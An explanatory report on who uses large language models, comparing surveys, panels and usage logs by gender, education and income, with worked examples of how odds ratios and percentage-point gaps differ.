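# Gender, education and occupation as predictors of who uses large language models, and of who believes that machines think like people

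## What it means to adopt a large language model, and how adoption is measured

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces language in reply to a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on LLMs. Most surveys ask about generative AI, a wider category that also includes systems that produce images, music, video or computer code. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and survey researchers have tracked who uses these tools and found that use varies with gender, education and occupation. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people believe that chatbots reason, have intentions or feelings, and make decisions as a person would. Studying how use relates to these beliefs first requires a definition of who counts as a user.

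### From hearing of a tool to using it every day

Adoption means that a person uses a tool, but an adoption figure means little unless it specifies how recent or frequent that use must be, and for what purpose. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 63.5% had ever used generative AI for any purpose, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had used it in the past week. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports an even wider range. Of the American workers surveyed in November 2025, 40.7% used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had done so daily.

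Many people who have heard of LLMs, or have access to one, do not use them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), found that 61% of the UK public had heard of LLMs while 40% had used one. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a hospital experiment in which patients were given a free chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. They used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, cites a study of 500 firms in which only about half of the software engineers had started using AI coding tools 18 months after their employer adopted them.

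Intensity of use is how often, for how long or for how many tasks an adopter uses the tool. It can be low even where adoption is high. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that in late 2024, 23% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted only 1 to 5% of all work hours. Exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks an LLM could speed up, whether or not anyone uses one. It is a poor measure of adoption. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared several exposure scores with actual use and found that they explain 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score.

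### Surveys, panels and logs

In a probability survey, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. DSIT (2026), the British government's science and technology department, sampled 83,694 addresses from the Royal Mail's file, wrote to each one, and offered a paper questionnaire to people who would not or could not answer online. It received 30,698 usable responses. Refusals can still bias the results of such a survey, and only about 21% of the adults at those addresses took part. Weighting can correct for differences in age or region, but not for differences in interest in technology, which nobody recorded.

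For an online panel, a company recruits volunteers to answer questionnaires for money, then fills quotas so that the sample resembles the population on chosen characteristics. How well this works depends a good deal on which characteristics are chosen. The Real-Time Population Survey, the source of the American figures above, sets targets for sex, age, ethnicity, education, marital status, income and region, and then weights the answers. Bick and colleagues report that its results match government surveys on characteristics it did not target, such as earnings and job tenure, and that its figure for ChatGPT use matches one from a survey that sampled addresses at random. Other panels are less tightly controlled. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and reports that its advertisement, which had "Generative AI" in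 the title, may have attracted people who already knew the subject.

Every survey of AI use relies on people knowing that they use it and being willing to admit it. Some do not know, because software makers build AI into specialised programs whose users never notice it (EIG, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute thought its own figure of 40% might be too low because search engines now include AI. Others may hide their use. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, and the two answers differed by about 30 points. Shame about one's own use would explain this, but KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much their classmates use AI. Hidden use distorts a comparison of men and women most if one gender hides it more, because a difference in candour would then look like a difference in use.

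*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, from the St. Louis Fed, describes worker surveys that put AI use at 35 to 40%, while the main survey of American firms put it at 5 to 7%. The Fed's economists attribute most of this gap to measurement, and Allen's figures support them. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56.2% of workers, so the share of firms using AI will differ from the share of workers using it. The wording of the question also affects the result. When the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions", reported adoption in manufacturing rose by 7.5 points, more than doubling.

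Company logs record what people typed, so they don't rely on self-reports. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used such data from OpenAI. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample was 1.58 million messages from logged-in adults on consumer subscriptions, which excludes minors, business accounts and every rival product. These logs also exclude people who don't use ChatGPT, so they show the make-up of its users but not the adoption rate. eWeek reported, in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, that women were 42% of the ChatGPT website's users worldwide. If equal numbers of men and women could have visited, women's rate of use was 42/58, or 72%, of men's, but the rates for women and men might be 5% and 7%, or 50% and 69%.

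Logs usually don't record the user's job either. Bick and colleagues found that classifiers assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the task of editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT to polish a contract, for example, is hard to distinguish from an editor in the log.

Studies of usage logs also have to guess users' gender. Chatterji and his co-authors sorted users by first name, using sources that, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), included the American government's records of popular baby names. Many names are ambiguous, and some belong to men in one country and women in another. When a couple shares an account, the log shows one user, with the gender of whoever signed up. Random errors like these make the two groups look more alike than they are. Inferring gender from the conversations themselves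 is not much more reliable. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested a language model on this task with the histories of 1,057 users in four countries, and the model scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those users had donated their histories and stated their gender, which removes the guesswork but again limits the sample to volunteers.

Web-traffic and browsing data cover many products at once and come out quickly. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses them because official surveys cover too few countries and years. But these data are usually recorded by device or household rather than by person. The browsing records in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) come only from home computers, so they exclude use on phones and at the office, and they cannot distinguish one spouse from the other.

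### Three British estimates

Estimates of the share of people in the UK who have ever used these tools depend heavily on the method. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the share at 40%; Ipsos, in *Generative AI and Audiences*, a study for the BBC, at 58%; and Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, at 92.7%. DSIT's survey, from the same winter as Enock and Margetts's, provides a useful fourth estimate.

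| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | October–November 2024 | 3,513 adults from a randomly recruited panel, 222 of them by telephone | An LLM, for at least one task on a list | 40% |
| Ipsos | April–May 2025 | 2,000 people aged 16–75, online | Generative AI tools | 58% |
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | 2,002 Prolific members, matched to the UK on age, gender and region | An AI chatbot, ever | 92.7% |
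| DSIT | November 2025–March 2026 | 30,698 people aged 16 and over, random addresses, online or paper | Generative AI, in the last three months | 59% |

The first three rows are not a reliable measure of growth, because the surveys counted different kinds of use and covered different age groups. The 40% was published in 2025 and the 58% in 2026, but the fieldwork was only about six months apart. Some of the rise is probably real. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered the UK and five other countries in two successive years, found that the share who had ever used a standalone generative AI system rose from 40% to 61%. But Ipsos asked about a wider class of tools and left out people over 75, a group in which DSIT found little use (18% among those aged 75 to 84). The Ada Lovelace Institute counted only people who had used an LLM for a task it named,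 such as searching for answers, writing emails or applying for a job. Asking about "AI" instead of LLMs can produce very different figures. In *AI skills for life and work*, a random-sample survey from early 2024, 73% of UK adults had used AI in the past month, months before the survey that found 40% for LLMs.

The 92.7% is higher than DSIT's figure partly because "ever" includes people who tried a chatbot once. Enock and Margetts also recorded how often people used LLMs. Excluding those who used one less than once a month or had tried one only once or twice leaves about 80% of the sample, which is still well above the 56% that DSIT found had used text or speech AI at any point in three months. Education explains little of the remaining gap. Graduates made up 58.9% of the Prolific sample, and DSIT found use among 75% of graduates and 48% of people with other qualifications, so a DSIT sample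 with that many graduates would have given at most 64%, instead of 59%.

Most of the excess must therefore come from the kind of people who join Prolific. About 89% of the respondents rated their digital skills as good or very good, and Enock and Margetts say the rates of use they found are unlikely to represent the UK population. The sample is better suited to comparisons among users, such as what men and women use chatbots for. Even those comparisons need caution, because women on Prolific may resemble the men there more than women in general resemble men.

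### Points, percentages and odds

The same two adoption rates can produce different measures of the gender gap. Cranney, Delecourt and Koning combined studies with roughly 319,000 respondents, and Poets&Quants (2026) gives their result as 47.8% for men and 39.3% for women, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. Men are therefore 22% more likely than women to use generative AI (the gap divided by the women's rate), and women are 18% less likely than men (the gap divided by the men's rate).

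Many studies report an odds ratio instead, because the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes produces one. Odds are the share who use a tool divided by the share who do not. If half of men use it, their odds are 1; if nine in ten do, their odds are 9. The odds ratio for women is women's odds divided by men's, which for the two rates above comes to 0.71. To turn odds back into a rate, divide them by one plus themselves. An odds ratio of 0.40 then gives the following:

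| Men's rate | Men's odds | Women's odds | Women's rate | Gap in points | Women less likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 4% | 6 | 57% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 | 29% | 21 | 43% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.6 | 78% | 12 | 13% |

The same odds ratio can correspond to a gap of 6, 21 or 12 percentage points. As a tool spreads from few people to nearly all, a constant odds ratio makes the percentage-point gap widen and then shrink, so anyone reporting that the gender gap has narrowed needs to state which measure they used. The gap in the last row also looks larger when non-users are compared, since women are more than twice as likely as men not to use the tool (22% against 10%).

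Writers, including researchers, often confuse odds with rates. eWeek used "20% less likely" in its headline and "22% lower odds" in its text. These describe the same gap between women and men only if about 11% of men use the tool. If half of men use it, 22% lower odds make women 12% less likely to use it. Enock and Margetts write that weekly users were between 3.27 and 4.54 times more likely than others to trust information from LLMs, but these figures are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 3.4 could mean, for example, that 80% of weekly users and 54% of others trust the information, which would make weekly users about one and a half times as likely to trust it.

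### Prediction and cause

Men and women hold different jobs, so a plain comparison of their adoption rates mixes gender with occupation. Controlling for occupation means comparing men and women within the same occupational category and then averaging the differences; a regression does this for many characteristics at once. Suh and Oh controlled for age, education, income, working hours, occupation and industry, among other things, and men were still 6.7 percentage points more likely than women to have adopted generative AI. Korean workers who earn more use the tools more, but in the same regression the effect of income is indistinguishable from zero, probably because high earners tend to be graduates in office jobs. Income therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction that already accounts for a worker's job and schooling.

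Controlling for occupation may not account for all the differences in people's work, because two people with the same job title may do quite different things. Suh and Oh mention this as a possible reason for the gap that remained. The control can also remove part of gender's effect. If being a woman makes a person less likely to become a programmer, and programmers use LLMs heavily, then gender affects adoption partly through occupation, and a comparison within occupations leaves that part out. Neither gap is the "true" one, because the raw gap measures the overall difference between men and women, while the adjusted gap measures the difference within occupations.

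Experiments give better evidence about causes, but only for what the experimenter can assign. *Directional AI Advice* randomly assigned the offer of a chatbot, so the offer caused the 17-point rise in use. Among patients who were offered it, men, younger people and people with jobs took it up more often, but the experiment did not randomize who accepted. Such self-selection can mislead badly. Imas cites Danish records showing that workers who took up ChatGPT already earned more before it existed, so simply comparing their pay with non-users' pay later would overstate the chatbot's effect.

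Research on beliefs faces the same difficulty, because a survey that asks about use and trust on the same day cannot show which came first. Weekly users in Enock and Margetts' panel trusted LLMs far more than other respondents did. Regular use may build trust, or people who trust a chatbot may use it more often.

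## How men and women differ in their use

In most surveys, more men than women use generative AI, but the size of the difference depends on the year and on what counts as use. In the United States, nearly equal shares of men and women now use chatbots, but men still use them more often and use a larger number of different chatbots.

### The pooled estimate and the early platform figures

Business-school researchers at Harvard and Berkeley have been collecting surveys of AI use by gender since 2024. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Cranney and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 studies of 100,000 people in 26 countries. Otis and colleagues later expanded this to 18 studies and more than 140,000 people. They found that men used AI more than women in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations, even where both had equal access to the tools. The latest version, by Cranney,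 Delecourt and Koning, draws on 76 sources from more than 100 countries, as Ethier (2026) reports in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*. Its pooled estimate is that 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women use AI.

The 8.5-point gap is an average across different years, countries and definitions of use, so it doesn't describe any one population at any one date. The trend is more informative. According to Ethier, the relative gap (how much likelier men are than women to use the tools) narrowed at first but has stayed at around 16% since early 2025. The narrowing may really have stalled, or the newer studies may cover countries or groups in which women started later.

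The researchers also estimated the share of women among visitors to the AI companies' own sites. From November 2022 to May 2024, women made up on average 42% of ChatGPT's roughly 200 million monthly users, as reported in The Wall Street Journal's *The Large Gender Gap in Who Uses AI* (2025). They were 42.4% of users at Perplexity, an AI search engine, and 31.2% at Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. If equal numbers of men and women could have used Claude, a woman was less than half as likely as a man to do so. eWeek reports that women accounted for 27.2% of downloads of ChatGPT's phone app. The website and app estimates for ChatGPT differ by 15 points, so neither is a precise measure of who used it in those years.

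Surveys from the same period also found wide gaps. *Gen AI gender gap*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reported that 50% of American men and 37% of American women had used generative AI in the previous 12 months. Female workers in Denmark were 20 percentage points less likely than male workers to use ChatGPT, according to Chicago Booth.

### American adults in 2024 and 2026

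The clearest sign of change comes from *The gender gap in AI* (2026) by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It compares a survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026 with one from 2024. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. By February 2026, the figures were 50% and 47%. Park (2026) republished these results in October in *The Gender Gap in AI*, but they still come from the February survey.

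The question changed between the two surveys. In 2024 the pollsters asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and asked whether they had "ever used" one. The new wording may have raised or lowered both figures, but it seems unlikely to explain why the gap narrowed, because it would have had to add eight points more to women's rate than to men's. The gap also narrowed by another measure, the odds ratio for women, which rose from 0.61 to 0.89, where 1 would mean equal use.

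The survey can't show whether the gap has closed completely or a small one remains. If about half of the respondents were men, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 3 points between men and women, and weighting the answers widens that margin.

Daily chatbot use is less equal, at 27% of men and 20% of women. Among chatbot users, 54% of men and 43% of women use one every day. Men also use a wider range of products.

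| Product | Men who use it | Women who use it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 44% | 0 |
| Gemini | 29% | 20% | 9 |
| Copilot | 22% | 13% | 9 |
| Meta AI | 13% | 15% | −2 |
| Grok | 11% | 4% | 7 |
| Claude | 9% | 4% | 5 |
| Character.ai | 4% | 2% | 2 |

Based on the column totals, men who use chatbots have used an average of about 2.6 of these seven, and women about 2.2. Women have caught up with men in using ChatGPT, the product most people try first, but not most of its rivals. For Claude, the percentages imply that women are about 31% of American users, almost exactly the worldwide share in Otis and colleagues' platform data for the period up to May 2024. The match is partly luck, because the percentages are small and rounded and the two figures cover different populations. Still, there is no sign here that Claude's users have become more balanced by gender, as ChatGPT's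 have.

Men are also more likely than women to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% versus 25%). These are shares of all adults, so a small part of the difference exists because slightly more men use chatbots. Assuming that only users said yes, about 70% of male users and 53% of female users say chatbots help their productivity. More frequent use could explain some of this difference, since daily users have more chances to find a chatbot useful. The differences are smaller for how informed people feel (30% of men, 26% of women) and for creativity (23% and 19%), and there is no difference for relationships (6% each).

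*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among workers, men were more likely than women to say that AI saved them time. Both results depend on people's own judgement of what AI does for them, and men and women may judge the same benefit differently.

### What first names show about ChatGPT's users

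Chatterji and colleagues inferred the gender of ChatGPT's users from their first names. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of active users had masculine names, according to a passage that Belshaw quotes in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*. By June 2025, that share had fallen to 48%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that feminine names rose from 37% of the names that could be classified in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

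The shift has continued. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with feminine names made up over half of the users whose names could be classified in the first quarter of 2026.

Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) cautions that OpenAI's method of inferring gender from names can indicate broad trends but does not measure use by gender accurately. If the method misclassifies 10% of men as women and 10% of women as men, and women's true share is *x*, the reported share is 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), or 0.1 + 0.8*x*. A reported 37% then means a true share of about 34%, and a reported 52% means 52.5%. Equal error rates can't push the result past 50%, so they could not have turned a male majority into a female one. Unequal error rates could, as could a difference between the people whose names OpenAI can classify and those whose names it leaves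 out.

The name data are also hard to reconcile with the website estimates. Masculine names were about 80% of the total soon after launch and 63% in January 2024, while the website estimates average 42% women from November 2022 to May 2024. The two series cover somewhat different groups, since the website estimates count visitors and the name data count account holders with classifiable names. The direction of change within one series is more reliable than a comparison between the two.

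Worldwide parity can hide large national differences. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where users with feminine names send the most messages relative to those with masculine names. Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali are at the other extreme. The gap in India is beginning to narrow, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*. OpenAI leaves out countries where it can't classify at least half of active users' names, so these lists may be incomplete.

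Because women's share of users differs between countries, their worldwide share can change even if it stays the same within every country. If women are 60% of users in one country and 20% in another, and the first country grows from half of all users to three quarters, women's overall share rises from 40% to 50%. A changing mix of countries probably does not explain ChatGPT's trend. Growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, which contain all five countries listed at the masculine extreme, so the changing mix may even have held the feminine share down.

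Women's share of ChatGPT's users could also rise because men leave for other chatbots. The American survey can't rule this out, because it asked which products people ever use, not which they use most. But it found men well ahead of women in using Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude, so an even split between men and women on ChatGPT does not imply an even split among chatbot users as a whole.

### Age

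The gender gap in chatbot use is smaller among younger adults, at least in Italy. For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. They found that 87% of the men and 75% of the women had used a chatbot in the past 12 months. With age, education, income and region held constant, women's odds of use were 0.40 times men's. Women were an estimated 5.0 percentage points less likely than men to use a chatbot at ages 18 to 34, and 17.3 points less likely at 65 and over. These two estimates also adjust for experience with older language tools, such as machine translation and voice assistants.

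The regression does not test whether being a woman matters more for use at 70 than at 25. It has a single term for gender, so it assumes the same odds ratio at every age (0.44 in the version with earlier experience). To test for a difference, the researchers would have to let the odds ratio vary with age. The gap in percentage points grows because fewer older people use chatbots. Some 92% of the youngest group had used one, against 61% of the oldest. If 95% of young men use chatbots, an odds ratio of 0.44 puts young women at 89%, a gap of 6 points. If 70% of older men do, the same ratio puts older women at about 50%, a gap of 20 points. These rough figures are close to the published ones.

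The gap in percentage points is still the useful number for planning a training course, because it shows how many more women than men of each age have never used a chatbot. It also suggests that the gap among older Italians could shrink simply because more of them take up chatbots, as happened among the young.

The sample limits how far these figures apply to Italy as a whole. Respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging groups or in newspapers, and 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population. Savoldi and colleagues argue that a sample this educated probably understates the country's digital divides. That is plausible for age and schooling but less clear for gender, since either the women or the men who answer an online survey about AI may be unusually interested in it.

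### What men and women use chatbots for

A single adoption rate also combines uses that are more common among men with uses that are more common among women. Enock and Margetts asked the weekly users in their British panel about five kinds of use. For each, they compared men's odds of using LLMs that way at least occasionally with other respondents' odds, controlling for age, education and political orientation.

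| Purpose | Weekly users who do this at least occasionally | Odds ratio for men |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks, such as writing, coding and factual searches | 91% | 1.48 (borderline) |
| Planning and brainstorming | 75% | No significant difference |
| Personal and emotional support | 31% | 0.68 |
| Deep and meaningful conversation | 25% | No significant difference |
| Role-play and chatting with characters | 14% | 1.51 |

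Given how common each activity is, these odds ratios imply that roughly 93% of men and 90% of women use LLMs for practical tasks, and about 17% of men and 12% of women use them for role-play. Women are more likely than men to use them for emotional support, at an estimated 35% compared with 27%.

The practical-task result is also the least certain of the three. If men and women did not differ, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% cutoff for significance. Enock and Margetts call the result marginal in their results section but significant in their discussion.

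These comparisons cover only people who already use an LLM every week, so they can't show whether more women than men in Britain turn to chatbots for support. In Pew Research Center's survey of all American adults, women were also more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support or advice (11% against 8%). Equal shares of men and women, 4% each, used them for companionship. That doesn't contradict the British result on role-play, because the British question also covered acting out fictional scenarios. American men were twice as likely as women to have used Character.ai, which offers chatbots that play characters, though very few of either sex had.

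American men were more likely than women to use large language models to search for information (45% against 39%) and for fun or entertainment (28% against 22%). For medical advice, diet and fitness, and making images or videos, the differences were 2 percentage points or less. The larger gaps may partly reflect the gap in daily use, because searching and entertainment suit frequent, casual use.

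### Has the gap closed, or moved to heavier use?

These figures are commonly read as showing either that women started later and have now caught up, or that the gap has shifted from whether people use language models at all to whether they use them often, use them for work or pay for them. The surveys that give separate rates for men and women allow a partial test of these readings.

| Survey | Use counted | Men | Women | Gap in points | Men more likely by |
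|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gen AI gender gap*, US, published 2024 | Past 12 months | 50% | 37% | 13 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center, US, 2024 | Ever | 39% | 28% | 11 | 39% |
| Pew Research Center, US, 2026 | Ever | 50% | 47% | 3 | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, US, 2026 | Daily | 27% | 20% | 7 | 35% |
| Pew Research Center, US, 2026 | For work, employed adults | 40% | 35% | 5 | 14% |
| Savoldi and colleagues, Italy, 2025 | Past 12 months | 87% | 75% | 12 | 16% |

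In some countries, there is strong evidence that women have caught up with men in whether they use AI at all. In Australia, 50.3% of AI users were men and 49.7% were women, according to Roy Morgan's *AI usage shows an even gender split* (2026). In Ukraine, 69% of women used AI, compared with 59% of men, according to 24 Канал's *Чоловіки чи жінки* ("Men or women", 2026). But Italy still had a wide gap in 2025, and the pooled estimate has barely changed since the start of that year.

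Even within the United States, whether a gender gap appears depends on how use is measured. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) combined a survey of more than 5,000 adults with records of desktop browsing. Women were more likely than men to say in the survey that they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no significant difference. Women may be less willing to report their use, or less likely to think of it as AI. The browsing records also miss phone use, and the sample may have been too small to detect a modest gap.

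Every American source that measures frequent use shows a gap between men and women. In the browsing records, men who used AI spent 4.6% of their browsing time on it, compared with 2.9% for women who used it. Lean In, an organisation that campaigns for women's advancement at work, puts men's rate of daily use 22% higher than women's, a smaller gap than the 35% in the table.

*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found a gap in frequent personal use as early as 2023, when 14.3% of men and 9.7% of women often used generative AI in their private lives. A year later the rates were 20.4% and 14.7%. The gap had grown from 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points, but men's relative lead had shrunk from 47% to 39%. The gap in frequency therefore already existed when men were also more likely to use generative AI at all. Women have caught up in any use, at least in America, which has made the older gap in frequency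 easier to see.

That gap may close in turn. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of workers in 35 European countries, raises the possibility that women adopt later but eventually catch up. The American figures fit this idea, because men's relative lead in daily use in 2026 is about the same as their relative lead in any use was in 2024. But one year's figure for daily use can't show whether the difference is shrinking. The pooled estimate counts against a simple delay, since a gap that closed by itself should have kept narrowing after early 2025. Ethier reports that Cranney and her co-authors expect growing familiarity to reduce the gap further, but expect obstacles in workplaces and society to keep it from disappearing.

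Evidence that the gap has moved to work is weaker. In the 35 European countries, men's rate of use at work was 4.1 points higher than women's in 2024. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* the work gap was smaller than the gap in personal use and fell from 3.5 to 2.2 points between 2023 and 2024. The American work gap in 2026 was larger, at 5 points, but the country and the question differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown.

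The evidence on paid use is indirect. Cranney and her co-authors found that women spend less time than men on the ten most visited AI tools, and that the difference is wider for the most advanced ("frontier") products. People who prefer advanced products may be more likely to pay for them, but many people use them for free.

Men and women may also differ in which ChatGPT products they use, even though its overall audience is balanced. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers the free plan and three paid ones, but its comparison by first name does not separate them. Since free users can outnumber subscribers many times over, men could hold most of the subscriptions even if women made up half of all users. The data also exclude ChatGPT's business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps on a user's behalf).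 If most Codex users are men, the published share of feminine names does not reflect it.

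## Education and use

Use of generative AI differs more by education than by gender. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), an official survey of the European Union, 49% of people with a high level of education had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 22% of people with a low level. The figures were 35% for men and 30% for women. American surveys show a similar pattern. Graduates also differ from other people in their jobs, incomes and skills, so these figures do not show how much of the gap is due to education itself.

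### Rates by qualification

Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* reports a survey of 5,123 American adults from early 2025. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) studied workers in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed 25,146 Americans, drawn at random from the commercial survey panel Dynata, in six quarterly waves between December 2024 and March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI for their jobs. The share who did rose to about 30% in early 2025 and then levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s. The rates by education come only from the first wave, so they don't show whether the education gap changed.

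Two more American sources used AmeriSpeak, a survey panel run by NORC at the University of Chicago. One is NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The other is a survey from June 2025. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* describes that survey, and The EDU Ledger's *AI Use Widespread for Personal Tasks But Lags in Workplace* gives its rates of work use.

| Survey | Use counted | High school or less | Some college | Bachelor's degree | Postgraduate degree |
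|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | ChatGPT, ever | 18% | 33% | 51% | 52% |
| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | ChatGPT, for work | 17% | 25% | 36% | 45% |
| Hartley and colleagues, December 2024 | Generative AI, for work | about 20% | about 20% | 37% | nearly 50% |
| Brookings, June 2025 | Generative AI, for work | 12% | 20% | 33% | (included in 33%) |
| NORC, November 2025 | AI, at work, at least occasionally | 38% | 48% | 74% | (included in 74%) |
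| NORC, November 2025 | AI, in personal life, at least occasionally | 50% | 60% | 78% | (included in 78%) |

Brookings found that 33% of graduates used generative AI for work in June 2025, and NORC, using the same panel, found 63% in August. NORC asked about "AI" in general and counted occasional use, which probably explains most of the difference. The education groups rank in the same order in every survey.

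A postgraduate degree makes almost no difference to whether Americans have tried ChatGPT, but it raises use at work by 9 percentage points. Hartley and colleagues found a similar pattern. This is a first sign that part of the education gap comes from graduates' jobs.

In Europe, 26% of people with a medium level of education use generative AI, barely more than among those with a low level. The low group probably includes many teenagers still at school, and 64% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 use generative AI. According to Euronews (2026), students use AI the most in all 25 EU countries it compared, and in Ireland people with a low level of education use it more than people at other levels. Figures by highest qualification group undergraduates with school leavers, so they understate the difference between graduates and non-graduates of the same age.

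Census Bureau data from June 2025 show AI use rising even more steeply with education, from 29.6% of Americans without a high school diploma to 74.9% of those with a bachelor's degree. But USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) explains that respondents reported use by anyone in their household. A parent whose teenager uses a chatbot for homework therefore counts as a user, which may be why people aged 40 to 54 reported more use than those aged 25 to 39.

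### What a degree may stand for

Graduates tend to do different work, and they may have better computer skills, higher incomes and stronger habits of reading and writing, any of which could lead them to use LLMs more. Suh and Oh's Korean regression comes closest to separating these factors, because it includes motivation and wealth as well as schooling, occupation and income. The table gives the difference in adoption between workers with each qualification and otherwise similar workers who finished high school. The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, show how far chance could have moved each estimate.

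| Highest qualification | Difference from high school, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school or less | +16.9 | −3 to 37 |
| Middle school | +27.2 | −4 to 59 |
| Two- or three-year college | +2.5 | −2 to 7 |
| Four-year college | +12.8 | 9 to 17 |
| Master's degree | +17.8 | 11 to 24 |
| Doctorate | +33.3 | 22 to 44 |

The high estimates for the least educated workers are too imprecise to rely on, most likely because the survey included few of them. A short college course makes no clear difference, but a four-year degree adds about twice as much as being male does in the same regression. Ten more working hours a week add 2.3 points. Suh and Oh also found more adoption among more motivated workers.

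Researchers could separate the effect of work from that of schooling by comparing people with different schooling who do the same tasks. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* found that college-educated workers tend to hold highly exposed jobs, so those jobs probably explain some of the education gap in use. The Korean regression suggests that jobs don't explain all of it, although people in the same occupation can have different duties. Bick and colleagues found that some Americans use generative AI for more of their tasks than others who do similar work, so personal differences such as schooling may also matter.

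The education gap persists in private use, which doesn't depend directly on a person's job. In NORC's November 2025 poll, the gap between graduates and people with a high school education or less was 36 points at work and 28 points in personal life. This suggests that jobs don't explain the whole gap, though they could account for part of the private gap too, because some people may have picked up the habit at work.

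To isolate the effect of digital skill, researchers would need to test people's computer skills in the same survey that asks about AI, or run an experiment that trains a random half of non-users. The surveys above offer only indirect evidence, chiefly the reasons people give for not using AI. Among European non-users, 64% said their main reason was that they felt no need, and 14% said it was that they weren't sure how to use the tools. In the United States, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that six in ten people who don't use chatbots called lack of interest a major reason, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. These answers may understate the role of skill, since people who have never learned what a chatbot can do have little reason to feel they need one. They also describe non-users as a whole, so they don't show whether lack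 of skill is a more common obstacle for people with less schooling.

*Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, analysed a November 2025 survey in which about 16% of employed respondents said their employer offered AI training and around 38% considered such training important. The researchers, quoted in *Workers who want AI training the most are using it the least*, found that workers without a college degree were among those who valued training most but had the lowest rates of use and the least access to training. This suggests unmet demand, though only a trial could show whether training would close the gap in use.

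Income is clearly associated with use when nothing else is held constant. Hartley and colleagues found that about 20% of workers with incomes below $50,000 used generative AI at work, compared with nearly 50% of those above $200,000. They describe these incomes as workers' earnings, but their questionnaire asked for total household income, so a low-paid worker with a high-earning spouse could be counted in a high-income group. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income, 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income Americans used chatbots in February 2026.

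The Korean regression isolates the effect of income by comparing people with the same schooling. The estimated effect is near zero, and within the margin of error, doubling income raises adoption by at most about 1 percentage point. This is strong evidence that income is not the main reason for the education gap among Korean workers. The result is plausible because anyone can try ChatGPT for free, though income could still affect who pays for more advanced versions.

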